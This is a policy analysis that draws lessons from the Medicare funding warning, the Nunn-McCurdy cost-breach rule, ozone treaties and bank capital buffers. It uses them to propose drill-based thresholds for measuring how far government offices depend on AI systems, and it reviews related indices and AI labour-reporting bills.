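Congressional hearings on the economy followed public concern, which rose and fell with unemployment (a correlation of 0.71). Jones and Baumgartner conclude that Congress notices a weak economy only when citizens are anxious about it. This may be too strong, because public concern and unemployment moved so closely together that we cannot easily separate their effects with a regression. Hearings also peaked in 1981, before public concern and unemployment did, so they may have contributed to the concern.

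Congressional hearings on crime followed the FBI index of crimes reported to the police until about 1989, even in years when the public worried more about other things. The hearings matched surveys of crime victimization less well than they matched the index. Those surveys put violent crime near its peak in the early 1970s, when the FBI index was still rising. If the surveys were closer to the truth, Congress was responding to the FBI figure more than to crime itself. Spending on law enforcement then kept growing after crime fell in the 1990s. By then there were agencies and professional groups to defend the spending, and they could argue that falling crime proved the money was well spent.

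The pattern was strangest for poverty, which Congress took an interest in during the 1960s, when it was already falling fast. When poverty rose between 1978 and 1982, hearings and spending on income support did not rise with it. The negative link between poverty and congressional attention may partly reflect success, because anti-poverty programmes can reduce poverty while officials are still holding hearings about them. But that would not explain why Congress paid so little attention when poverty rose.

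Jones and Baumgartner suspect that the difference depends on how many voters feel threatened. At the peak of concern about each subject, almost three quarters of Gallup's responses named the economy, 27 percent named crime and only 12 percent named poverty. This is plausible, but they needed a different explanation for each subject and acknowledge that their findings do not generalise. They also warn against reading too much into any single mismatch, since in the 1950s and 1960s the economy competed for attention with the Cold War, Vietnam and unrest in American cities.

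The link to legislation was much weaker. The models explained 43 percent of the variation in economic lawmaking, but only 3 percent for crime and 5 percent for welfare. Counting laws is a crude measure of what Congress did, but the gap is too wide to dismiss.

### Ozone and carbon dioxide

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. No law specified how much ozone the world could lose before governments had to act. The United States nevertheless banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed a clear loss of ozone. Other propellants were available, so the ban was a fairly cheap first step. The chemical industry held off wider limits for several more years.

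British scientists had measured ozone above their Halley research station in Antarctica since the 1950s. In May 1985 they reported that spring levels were now more than a third lower than in earlier decades. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software delayed the alarm by flagging them as probable errors, and scientists were still checking them when the British results appeared.

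The discovery of this "ozone hole" surely added urgency to the negotiations over the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting CFCs that governments agreed in September 1987. It often gets the credit for the treaty, but it is hard to say how much it contributed because so much else changed between 1985 and 1987. Governments had already adopted a framework treaty in March 1985, two months before the British paper, and when they agreed the protocol, scientists had not yet established what caused the hole. By then DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had come to support international limits, and the Reagan administration was pressing for a strong agreement.

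At first, the Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It also required expert reviews at least every four years, and governments could tighten existing limits without negotiating a new treaty. They did so in 1990 and 1992, and eventually phased out about 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels. This resembles the method Lindblom described, in which officials take small steps and revise them as they learn more.

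Few slow problems are measured as well as the rise in carbon dioxide. Charles David Keeling began continuous readings on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, when the concentration was about 315 parts per million. It is now above 420. The 1992 climate convention commits governments to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate, but gives no number for that level. The 2015 Paris Agreement sets temperature goals and requires each government to make a new pledge every five years. Governments choose their own pledges and face no penalty for missing them.

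Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1990 and the early 2020s, though they would probably have risen further without climate policy. No government has ever been obliged to act because of a carbon dioxide reading from Mauna Loa. Responding was also much harder than it was for ozone, because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, whereas fossil fuels powered almost every part of the economy.

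Even an excellent indicator may not persuade the people in charge. Jones and Baumgartner describe a 2003 speech by James Inhofe, then chairman of the Senate's environment committee. Inhofe called catastrophic global warming a hoax and said no meaningful warming had occurred in the past century. They reply that this was untrue, but agree that climate models were imperfect and that the Kyoto treaty's emission targets would do little to lower temperatures. The Senate had a committee responsible for the issue, but its chairman used his position to oppose action.

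### A guide for bank capital

After the 2008 financial crisis, the countercyclical capital buffer was devised by the Basel Committee, where banking regulators from the main economies agree on common standards. Under the buffer, regulators make banks hold extra capital when lending is booming and let them use it when conditions turn bad. The committee chose the credit-to-GDP gap to guide these decisions. The gap is how far private debt as a percentage of GDP is above or below its long-run trend.

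If the gap is 2 percentage points or less, the guide recommends no buffer. If it is 10 or more, the guide recommends 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier loans more heavily. Between these two thresholds,

buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2)/8

so a gap of 6 points calls for a buffer of 1.25 percent. National regulators are supposed to take the guide into account but may depart from it.

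Regulators have set countercyclical capital buffers both above and below the guide's recommendation. In 2016 the credit-to-GDP gap was far above 10 points in both Hong Kong and mainland China. Hong Kong raised its buffer each year until it reached 2.5 percent at the start of 2019. China did not introduce a buffer until 2020, and then set it at zero. In Britain the gap was well below zero, so the guide recommended no buffer, yet the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had one of 1 percent in force by the end of 2018. The committee wanted some capital in reserve even in ordinary times, and it released the buffer when the pandemic began in March 2020.

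The British committee had good reason not to rely on the gap, which can produce false alarms and miss real risks. Suppose private debt equals 150 percent of GDP, exactly on trend, and a recession cuts GDP by 10 percent. Debt rises to about 167 percent of GDP even though nobody has borrowed more. Unless the trend also rises sharply, the guide calls for the full buffer just when banks need to draw on their capital.

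After a crash, the guide can fail to warn of a new boom. If debt falls from 180 to 150 percent of GDP while the trend stays at 170, debt could rise by 22 percentage points before the guide recommended any buffer. The trend would gradually adjust, but the boom might be well under way by then.

Regulators in Hong Kong and Britain could act partly because a single authority in each place made the decision. They could also start with a change of a fraction of a percent and reverse it within months. China had these advantages too, so they made action easier but did not guarantee it.

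### The Medicare funding warning

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, has one of the most explicit warnings in any law. Its money comes partly from dedicated sources, such as a payroll tax and members' premiums, and partly from general revenue, which also pays for the rest of government. Congress worried that the general-revenue share would keep growing, so in 2003 it required Medicare's trustees, who oversee its finances, to project that share every year.

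Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022), written by Congress's own research staff, explains the procedure:

1. The trustees check whether the share will exceed 45 percent in the current fiscal year or any of the next six.
2. If they find that it will in two annual reports in a row, they issue a funding warning.
3. The president must propose legislation in response within 15 days of submitting the next budget.
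4. Congress must consider legislation under a faster procedure than usual.

Congress does not have to pass anything, and no automatic cut or tax increase follows if it fails to.

The Medicare trustees issued warnings every year from 2007 to 2013 and again from 2018. According to Davis (2026), in *Medicare trustees release annual report on Medicare’s financial status*, their June 2026 report contained the ninth in a row. Only the first of the 16 warnings led to a proposal, which President Bush sent to Congress in February 2008, and Congress has never passed a law in response to any of them.

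Presidents avoided the duty by disputing it. When Bush signed the 2003 law, he declared that the Constitution leaves it to the president to decide what to recommend to Congress. The Obama administration later called the requirement advisory. The Congressional Research Service doubts this reading, because the law lets the president decide what to propose, and no court has accepted the claim in so broad a form. The House of Representatives voted in July 2008 to suspend its faster rules for the rest of that Congress, and suspended them again for the next one. Later Congresses kept the rules but did not use them.

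The warning was a reasonably accurate forecast. The share passed 45 percent in 2010, three years after the first warning and four years earlier than the trustees had projected in 2009. The warnings stopped between 2014 and 2017, partly because the trustees expected the 2010 health care law to raise revenue and lower spending. Congress had therefore eased the problem through a law that was not a response to the warning, so a count of official responses would not include it.

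It is less clear whether 45 percent is the right thing to watch. The Congressional Research Service used 2012 estimates, which put the share at 50.5 percent, to calculate what would lower it to the threshold. Any one of three changes would have been enough: $32.5 billion more in payroll tax, $59.0 billion less in hospital spending, or $108.2 billion less in spending on doctors and outpatient care. But the first two would not have reduced the general revenue that Medicare uses, because payroll taxes pay for most hospital care. A president could therefore have satisfied the rule without relieving the budget pressure that led Congress to create it.

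Critics also note that the share rises when patients move from hospital to outpatient treatment, which relies more on general revenue. This can happen even if the treatment costs less overall. The same 2003 law that created the warning added a prescription drug benefit, paid for largely from general revenue, which helped trigger the warning.

The trustees also project when the hospital fund will no longer be able to pay its bills in full, and politicians take this warning more seriously. In 2021 the projected date was 2026. It is now 2033, when income would cover 89 percent of costs. AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, points out that Congress has never let the fund run out, though Congress does not deserve all the credit because better economic conditions can also delay the date. If the fund did run out, hospitals would be short of money, whereas a president who ignores the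 45 percent warning suffers no comparable consequence.

### Cost overruns in weapons programmes

In 1982 Congress required the Defense Department to report large cost increases in its biggest weapons programmes. The rule is named after its sponsors, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* says they expected embarrassment to make senior officials ask whether a programme was still worth its price. Senator John Tower compared reporting increases after they had happened to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

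The rule tracks cost per unit, such as the cost of each aircraft. It compares the latest figure with the programme's original estimate and with the current one, which officials may have revised. In June 2025 the thresholds were as follows, according to Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025):

| Type of breach | Growth over current estimate | Growth over original estimate | Main consequence |
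|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% | Report to Congress |
| Critical | 25% | 50% | Cancellation, unless the defence secretary certifies the programme |

The certificate must state that the programme is essential to national security, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that the programme matters more than those whose funding will be cut to pay for it, and that its managers can control further cost increases. Officials must also investigate the cause and restructure the programme.

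Between 2007 and 2015 there were 37 breaches, 24 of them critical. Most programmes carried on. The Congressional Research Service names four that the department cancelled after a breach, one in 2001 and the others between 2008 and 2011. More recently, the projected cost of the Sentinel nuclear missile rose by 81 percent and the defence secretary certified the programme anyway, as the campaign group POGO notes. Certification does not necessarily mean the rule failed, because a weapon can be worth buying at a higher price. The test is whether officials seriously reconsidered the programme, which a count of cancellations cannot show.

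Breaches have become less common. They averaged about 5.7 a year over the 13 years from 1997 and 2.4 a year over the ten years from 2012. Few analysts think the decline shows that the rule deters overspending. Tighter budgets, fewer new programmes, better cost estimates and the cancellation of troubled programmes could all have contributed.

Some breaches were false alarms. The Air Force planned to buy 24,000 small guided bombs and then cut the order to 12,600 because it needed fewer. The cost of making each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the development costs were spread over about half as many bombs, so the cost per bomb including development rose by 17 percent. That counted as a significant breach. In 2011 Congress relaxed the consequences of critical breaches caused mainly by changes in the quantity ordered.

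The rule also misses large cost increases. By 2016 the first two ships of a new class of aircraft carrier had cost overruns of 22.9 and 24.0 percent, but the rule applied to the class as a whole, so there was no breach. It also excludes the cost of operating and maintaining a weapon, which analysts put at two thirds or more of its lifetime cost. A manager could therefore avoid a breach by choosing a design that is cheap to buy but expensive to run.

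Officials found ways round the Nunn-McCurdy rule, which requires the Pentagon to report large cost overruns to Congress. They used to revise a programme's cost estimate upwards, which reset its measured cost growth to zero. In 2006 Congress required costs to be compared with the original estimate as well, and eleven programmes that had looked acceptable turned out to have significant breaches. The manager of a Marine Corps helicopter programme reportedly cut an order from 105 to 58 aircraft "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach".

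The warning often comes after production has begun, when it is harder to change course, as it did in 20 of the 37 breaches. *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, from GAO, the congressional audit office, had earlier reported that nearly 40 percent of breaches came after the decision to start production. The paperwork adds to the delay. In 1983 the defence secretary had to certify a programme within 97 days of the end of the quarter in which the breach occurred, but by 2016 this could take 195 days or more. The department defends some of this time, saying that a manager's first suspicion may be wrong and that officials may still be able to bring the cost down.

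### What the effective measures had in common

| Measure | Threshold for action | Required action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | None | Expert reviews, once the protocol was in force | Early ban on spray cans, then a treaty that governments repeatedly tightened |
| Carbon dioxide | None | A new national pledge every five years | Some policies, but emissions kept rising |
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 2 points, rising to the full buffer at 10 | Regulators consider the guide | Hong Kong acted and China did not; Britain acted for other reasons |
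| Medicare general revenue | 45% within seven years, in two reports running | President proposes a law and Congress considers one | 16 warnings, one proposal, no law |
| Weapon cost per unit | 25% or 50% growth for a critical breach | Cancellation unless certified | Most programmes continued, a few ended |

A numerical threshold was neither necessary nor sufficient for government action. Governments dealt with ozone depletion without one, and presidents ignored the Medicare threshold year after year. In the friction model, a published figure makes a problem easier to notice but does little to make people agree on a remedy.

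The default action seems to matter more. A weapons programme with a critical breach ends unless the defence secretary signs a certificate, so anyone who wants to continue it has to defend it in writing. With Medicare, anyone who prefers to do nothing can wait. Congress made cancellation the default for weapons in 2009. Before then, there was one cancellation in 2001, the earliest officials could recall, and another in 2008. Two more followed within a few years of the change. This fits the idea that the default matters, but the numbers are tiny and defence budgets were tightening at the time.

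Making someone responsible for responding to an indicator helped only where they had both the power and a reason to act. The Medicare law gave this responsibility to the president, who could not pass a bill alone and would have had to propose higher taxes, higher premiums or lower payments to hospitals. The Bank of England's committee could decide by itself, and it acted even though the indicator did not show a need for action.

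Medicare also had a solution at hand, in the sense that everybody knew which taxes or payments could change. Ozone was different because a useful first step cost little. Companies could replace the gas in spray cans long before they could replace it in every refrigerator. Bank regulators could likewise begin with a small buffer. An inexpensive start also makes mistakes easier to correct, which matters when the indicator is as unreliable as the credit gap.

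Someone also has to maintain the rule. Congress had amended the Nunn-McCurdy rule nine times by 2016, partly to stop officials from resetting their estimates and to deal with false alarms. The House suspended the Medicare procedure a little over five months after receiving the first proposal under it.

Five cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. The cases are well known partly because of how they turned out, and there are almost as many possible explanations as cases. Ozone and carbon dioxide differ in the cost of a first step, but also in how many companies and countries had to change. Cancelling a weapon hurts a contractor and some towns, while changing Medicare affects tens of millions of patients and taxpayers, so the default may not explain why the two American rules had different results.

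A better test would compare decisions about programmes just above and just below a threshold. Weapons programmes with 24 percent cost growth are probably much like those with 26 percent, except that officials must justify continuing the second group. If officials restructured or cancelled the second group far more often, the rule would explain the difference. Even this test could mislead, because managers who expect to cross a threshold may change the programme to stay below it, as the helicopter order shows.

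## What an indicator of AI dependence would have to do

Officials could easily ignore an indicator of AI dependence, as they did most of the Medicare warnings. In the friction model, an indicator makes a difference if it gets officials to do more about the problem each year or lowers the threshold at which they respond in full. Publishing the indicator does neither unless somebody has to act on it.

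### Small steps every year or an earlier large one

In the earlier example of constant growth, AI dependence adds 0.5 to the signal every year and the threshold, C, is 3. The government avoids a jump if its partial response, λ, is at least 0.5/3, or about 0.17. An indicator could raise λ from 0.1 to 0.2 if, for example, a bad result required managers to train a few more people each year.

The alternative is to lower the threshold. With C at 1 and λ still at a tenth, the government makes its first full response in year 3, with a size of 1.36 instead of 3.06. It then makes another of the same size every three years.

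| | C = 3, λ = 0.1 | C = 3, λ = 0.2 | C = 1, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First full response | Year 9 | Never | Year 3 |
| Size of that response | 3.06 | None | 1.36 |
| Most left undone at the end of any year | 2.56 | 2.0 | 0.86 |

Raising λ prevents the jump but leaves an accumulated error of about 2 indefinitely. Lowering the threshold C allows several medium-sized changes but leaves a much smaller error. Lowering C is better if the accumulated error is itself harmful, as it would be in an office that couldn't cope with an outage.

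An indicator can lower the threshold if people use it to agree on a remedy, and on who pays for it, while few of them depend on the AI system, because this leaves less to argue about later. Training staff costs the same with or without this early agreement.

Lower thresholds have a drawback if bandwagons enlarge every full response by half. The response in year 3 would then be 0.68 too large, compared with 1.53 for the jump in year 9. But there would be three such responses in nine years, with a total overshoot of 2.03. Acting early reduces the total excess only if officials review and correct each step before taking the next.

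### Allowing for faster growth

If the yearly signal starts at 0.5 and grows by 10 percent a year, a λ of 0.2 no longer prevents a jump, and the government makes one of 3.29 in year 8. By then the yearly signal is 0.97, and the share of the total signal that the government must deal with each year to hold it at 3 has nearly doubled, to 0.32. At a yearly signal of 2, that share would be two thirds. If the yearly signal rose above 3, no partial response would be enough.

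The same thresholds can therefore be right when dependence grows slowly and much too high when it grows quickly. Officials also need time to carry out their decisions. If training someone to assess claims takes a year, officials should ask how dependent the office will be in a year.

### Five requirements

The model and the earlier cases suggest five requirements for an indicator:

1. It should measure withdrawal cost rather than use.
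2. It should report both the level of dependence and how fast that level is changing.
3. Officials should fix the thresholds in advance, with an action for each, starting with something cheap.
4. One named official should have to act, and should have the money and authority to do so. If that official does nothing, the action should go ahead anyway, much as a weapons programme with a critical cost breach ends unless the defence secretary certifies it.
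5. Every action should have an end date and a review, so that a response to one bad result doesn't become permanent.

The first two requirements follow fairly directly from the arithmetic. The case for a named owner and a default action is weaker because it relies on only a few historical examples.

An office can lose an AI system even when the software works. In June 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to remove public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Anyone who had built a service on either model quickly had to find an alternative that worked.

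### A benefits office over four years

Another hypothetical benefits office gradually hands the assessment of claims to an AI system. Once a year, an outside auditor picks a team at random, takes it off the AI system and gives it copies of recent cases. The auditor records how many working days pass before the team can accurately decide a normal load of cases by hand. Claimants notice nothing, because the rest of the office works as usual.

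The table shows the results if nobody acts on them. The backlog column is the AI system's share of cases multiplied by the number of days until manual work is fully restored. It assumes the worst case, in which nobody decides any of those cases in the meantime.

| Year | Cases decided by AI | Days to restore manual work | Backlog, in days of normal work | Highest threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
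| 1 | 10% | 2 | 0.2 | None |
| 2 | 20% | 5 | 1 | 5 days |
| 3 | 35% | 15 | 5.3 | 15 days |
| 4 | 55% | 40 | 22 | 30 days |

Over the four years, the share of cases decided by AI grows by a factor of 5.5, the time to restore manual work by a factor of 20, and the backlog by a factor of 110. A rule based on use, such as a review once AI decides half of all cases, would not take effect until year 4. By then, withdrawing the AI could put the office more than a month's work behind before staff began to clear the backlog.

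Before year 1, the ministry attaches an action to each threshold:

| Result of the drill | Action | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days or more | Staff decide one case in 20 by hand every week and keep the written procedures up to date | Office manager |
| 15 days or more | The office gives the AI system no new types of case and trains a backup team with money already set aside | Head of the benefits service |
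| 30 days or more | Within six months, the office must be able to decide urgent claims by hand within five days, unless the minister publishes a signed exemption | Minister |

In year 2 the result is exactly 5 days, so the manager has to start the weekly practice, which takes few resources and raises λ. In year 3 the head of the service has to stop the expansion and train the backup team. The minister becomes involved only in year 4, when doing nothing would require a public explanation.

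The earlier actions should make the later ones unnecessary. If the pause in year 3 kept the AI system's share at 35 percent and the backup team brought the next result down to 9 days, the minister would never have to decide anything. If the result still rose to 40 days, the ministry would learn before an outage that weekly practice and a backup team were not enough.

These thresholds use only the level of dependence. To allow for its growth, the auditor could multiply each year's result by its ratio to the previous year's. In year 2 this gives 5 × 2.5, or 12.5 days, a little below the 15 that the office reaches in year 3. In year 3 it gives 15 × 3, or 45 days, so the minister would hear about the problem a year early. Adding the increase since the previous year instead would give 25 days, which is too few to alert the minister.

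A projection from two drills is unreliable because one unusually good result can make the next look like a sharp deterioration. It makes sense to start cheap preparations, such as booking trainers, based on the projection, but to wait for a measured result before imposing the more expensive duty.

The pause on new types of case would end after two results in a row below 10 days. If it ended as soon as the result fell to 14 days, the office might switch between pausing and expanding every year. The backup team's funding would lapse after two years unless a review found the team was still worth its cost. The agency in the earlier example, which hired eight more people than it needed after an outage, had no such rule.

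### Indices of AI dependence

*AI as Public Infrastructure* (Ibrahimov, 2025) proposes an Infrastructure Status Index, which is the closest to a ready-made measure of AI dependence. The index scores AI in a given sector and country on how essential, deeply embedded, legitimate and well governed it is. The scores are meant to show where governance has fallen behind adoption and whether AI has become public infrastructure, which would justify stricter obligations.

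Scoring each sector separately is sensible, because a country's hospitals may depend on AI far more than its courts do. The first two dimensions are also close to dependence. Legitimacy is less useful here, since people can fully accept a system that nobody could replace. If officials averaged the four scores, a high governance score could hide an office's lack of a fallback.

A companion paper, *Making Intelligence Public* (2025), gets closer to withdrawal cost. It argues that studies of how technologies spread rarely explain when adoption becomes irreversible. One sign it gives is that organisations stop maintaining manual fallbacks. But it regards irreversible adoption as an achievement, and its best outcome is a country where policy and public demand both favour AI and reliance on it has become stable. The benefits office in year 4 could do well on all three measures in the dashboard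 the paper proposes: how many of its commitments a government has fulfilled, how readily people take up new AI services, and how much adoption each unit of investment produces.

The same paper mentions some national practices that fit the requirements better. Denmark checks fallback procedures before a public AI system moves from a trial to use with citizens, and Estonia maintains spare capacity in X-Road, the system its agencies use to exchange data. In Britain, by contrast, regulators for each sector oversee AI, and even with a better index, there would still be no central authority responsible for deciding when dependence in health care, finance and transport has become a shared problem.

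Both of Ibrahimov's frameworks are still academic proposals. The companion paper applies its framework to Azerbaijan from 2012 to 2025 but describes this as an illustration and leaves testing for later.

*Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry* (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2026) presents another index, the AI Industrial Vulnerability Index. It covers the inputs that AI developers need, such as chips, energy and skilled people, and assumes that a developer cannot make up for a missing input with more of another. The index could help officials judge how likely a supplier is to fail, but not how that failure would affect a benefits office.

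Some proposals recommend policies but include no measure. In *As AI becomes cognitive infrastructure, policy-makers must govern for resilience*, Shafiabady warns that people who stop practising a kind of reasoning get worse at it, and recommends AI literacy, better design standards, oversight of influential platforms and accountable human decision-makers. These may be good ideas, but a government that adopted all four would still need a way to tell whether they were working.

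### Building capacity before regulating

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary. Governments would protect whistleblowers, test models, improve security, hire many more experts and require AI developers to report information about their most advanced models. Part of the reasoning is that recruiting specialists and setting up secure ways of sharing information takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious may be too late to respond proportionately.

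In the friction model, this preparation would lower the threshold, because an agency with staff, information and legal powers faces fewer obstacles. It might also reduce overshooting. Winter and Bullock expect a better-informed government to need less heavy-handed measures in an emergency, which fits the history of the Chernobyl conventions.

However, having the capacity does not commit a government to using it. The programme does not specify what evidence would require a government to act, and it focuses mainly on what advanced models can do. An agency could know a great deal about a new model's capabilities without knowing whether hospitals could manage without the old one.

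Winter and Bullock's argument about cost does not apply to dependence either. They want governments to spend almost unlimited money on preparation because they think AI could change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so even a 5 percent chance of a measure helping would justify it. A ministry deciding whether to train 20 backup assessors can't expect such an enormous benefit, and should compare the cost of the training with the losses it would prevent.

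Governments have adopted parts of this programme. A New York law signed on March 27, 2026 provides for an office to oversee developers' transparency and reporting, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). A rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to report to the federal government every few months, but officials abandoned it after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. Lau and colleagues report that Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review.

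### Rules that wait for a trigger

An if-then commitment is a rule that takes effect only when a stated condition occurs. Winter and Bullock recommend such rules as a flexible alternative to ordinary regulation. The best-known examples in AI concern dangerous capabilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define levels of risk at which they would not develop or deploy a model. These commitments are voluntary, so a company can rewrite its own. They also concern what a model can do rather than whether its users could manage without it.

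Two bills in Congress would make the unemployment rate a trigger in law. Senate Democrats led by Ron Wyden introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act in October 2026. It would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks, instead of the current standard of up to 26, once unemployment reached 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). In August, three House Democrats introduced a bill to tax large AI companies and spend the money on creating jobs. The tax rate would rise if unemployment did (Rep. Greg Casar, 2026, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*).

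Experience from the pandemic supports writing triggers into law in advance. *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*, by the American workers' rights group NELP, reports that Congress had to create three new benefit programmes while record numbers of claims were arriving, and that the agencies responsible had entered the crisis with their lowest funding in 50 years. If a trigger were already in law, officials would at least know what to pay.

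Unemployment is a well-established figure that no AI company can easily manipulate, but it is a poor indicator of dependence because it does not count people who retire, like the two payroll clerks. It can also rise because of an ordinary recession. That is no problem for Wyden's bill, since people who lose their jobs need support whatever the cause, but it is harder to justify raising a tax on AI because of a slump in house building. Whether the tax overshoots also depends on whether it falls as automatically as it rises.

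Fixed triggers can go out of date. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a California bill whose duties would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that agencies should be able to update such definitions without a new law.

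But an agency that can change a threshold can do so to avoid having to act, as Pentagon officials did when they revised their cost estimates. A reasonable compromise would be to let changes take effect only from the following year and to keep publishing results against the original threshold. A threshold in working days should also last longer than one in dollars of training cost, because technology may change how quickly an office can recover but not how soon a family needs its benefits.

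### Reports on how AI affects jobs

Legislators have put more effort into counting the jobs that AI affects. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* identifies six federal bills on the subject between March 2025 and March 2026, mostly about better data and training. It questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. It also recommends labour policies that can grow or shrink with AI's effects, which is similar to graduated actions.

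New York's experience justifies the doubts. Since 2025, the state has asked employers, on its form for announcing mass layoffs, whether AI played a part. According to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, no employer said that it had in the following year. Across the country, employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts from January to November 2026, or 21 percent of the total. It seems more likely that some employers preferred not to tick the box than that none of these cuts came under the New York rule. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the question will remain only a checkbox until the state explains what counts and whether employers must answer.

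| Measure | What employers report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | Whether AI contributed to a layoff | In use since 2025 |
| Connecticut's AI law | Whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technology | In effect since October 2026 |
| California's SB 951 | Whether AI is responsible for mass layoffs, relocations or terminations | Signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2027 |
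| New York AI Labor Information Act | Yearly effects on hiring, layoffs, hours and tasks | Passed in June 2026, awaiting the governor in early September |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Quarterly layoffs and other effects on jobs | Before both houses of Congress |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | AI's part in mass layoffs, with other data voluntary | Senate hearing in July 2026 |

The New York bill would give officials the most information. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) notes that it covers workplace tasks as well as jobs. It would apply to businesses with more than 50 employees, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* explains that the first reports would be due on March 1, 2027, and that employers would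 have 90 days to correct violations. In September, legislators were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to act on the bill (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026)).

The federal bills have moved slowly. Sen. Mark Warner (2025) and Josh Hawley introduced the Clarity Act, which would require both major companies and federal agencies to report. Warner has also sponsored a voluntary data-sharing scheme, which American Action Forum lists as in a Senate committee. Another bill on measuring AI's effects went to the same committee in June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4742* (2026). That month, two House members released a 269-page draft of a federal AI law that would also provide for monitoring of the labour market, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*.

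Layoffs would be an incomplete indicator of dependence even if every employer reported them honestly. At the hearing on the PREPARE Act, the economist Liya Palagashvili said the data on young workers in the most exposed fields looked more like slower hiring than layoffs. Justin Heck, a researcher on hiring, warned that a company that automates the demanding parts of its jobs may dismantle "the pipeline that produces its own future supervisors and managers" (Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026)). Such a company could report no layoffs for years while the time it needed to restore manual work kept rising.

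These reports could still help if they included a question about what would happen if an employer lost its AI system, such as how many working days it would need to do the same work without it. The answers would be rough guesses, but auditors could use them to decide where to run a drill. Carol Rogers, who directs a business research centre in Indiana, asked senators at the hearing for standard definitions to allow like-for-like comparisons. This question would need them too, since one employer might count the days until it could handle emergencies and another the days until everything was back to normal.

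According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, at least one state bill would require employers to estimate the percentage of positions affected by AI. The bill would also set up a two-year pilot to find out whether these reports were useful for policy.

### Cheating, false alarms and too many numbers

A manager who faces a pause at 15 days has a reason to report 14. The manager could warn the team in advance, choose a quiet week or let the best people take the test. An outside auditor who picks the team and the date can prevent most of this, and can grade the decisions as well as count them, so that a team can't finish quickly by approving everything. Auditors should also compare offices, because if many results fall just below a threshold and hardly any just above it, somebody is probably cheating. Mild first actions also help, because a manager has little reason to cheat to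 avoid a few hours of weekly practice.

Even a drill run honestly can give a wrong result. Suppose an office really needs 12 days to restore manual work, but drill results vary with a standard deviation of 3 days. About 16 percent of drills would then show 15 days or more and trigger an unnecessary pause. If the auditor repeats the drill with another team within a month and acts only when both results are too high, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 2.5 percent. An office that needs 20 days would still fail both drills about 91 percent of the time. These two-drill figures assume that the teams' errors are independent, which they would not be if, for example, both teams used the same outdated manual.

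Relying on the drill result alone could become another case of indicator lock. A team that can decide cases by hand might still not notice when the AI system is wrong, and ten offices might each have a good fallback that relies on the same 50 retired assessors. Adding indicators for these risks would help, but it would also produce more false alarms. Four independent indicators that each give a false alarm in 5 percent of years would together give at least one in about 19 percent of years. A warning from the extra indicators should therefore lead to an investigation, while the costly actions should depend on repeated drills.

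A harder problem is that other slow trends also deserve leaders' attention. If each had its own thresholds, ministers would soon ignore them all. In the benefits office, the minister therefore hears only about results of 30 days or more. Drills are also unnecessary where a failure would do little harm, as in the correspondence office described earlier.

The drills take longer as dependence grows. If the office has 200 staff who each work 220 days a year, a 2-day drill for a team of ten uses about 0.05 percent of the office's working time, and a 40-day drill uses about 0.9 percent. An auditor could reasonably stop a drill once it passed 30 days, because the highest threshold would already apply.

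AI companies are likely to resist rules that make their products look risky. In November 2026, New York Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users that answers may be wrong, although legislators had passed it almost unanimously. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other companies had lobbied against it. Hochul said she vetoed the bill because it also covered artistic work and might violate free speech protections. This is a serious legal argument, so the veto doesn't prove that lobbying decided the matter, but it shows that a large legislative majority may not be enough to enact such a rule.

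Confidential reporting may meet less opposition. Winter and Bullock note that the companies covered by Biden's proposed reporting rule asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. A government can avoid much of this opposition by starting with its own offices, where it can order a drill without regulating any company.

### Dependence that is worth its cost

A high result does not always mean that an office should depend on AI less. An office that needs 40 days to return to manual work might be able to switch to another supplier's system in two days, which would be enough if only one company failed.

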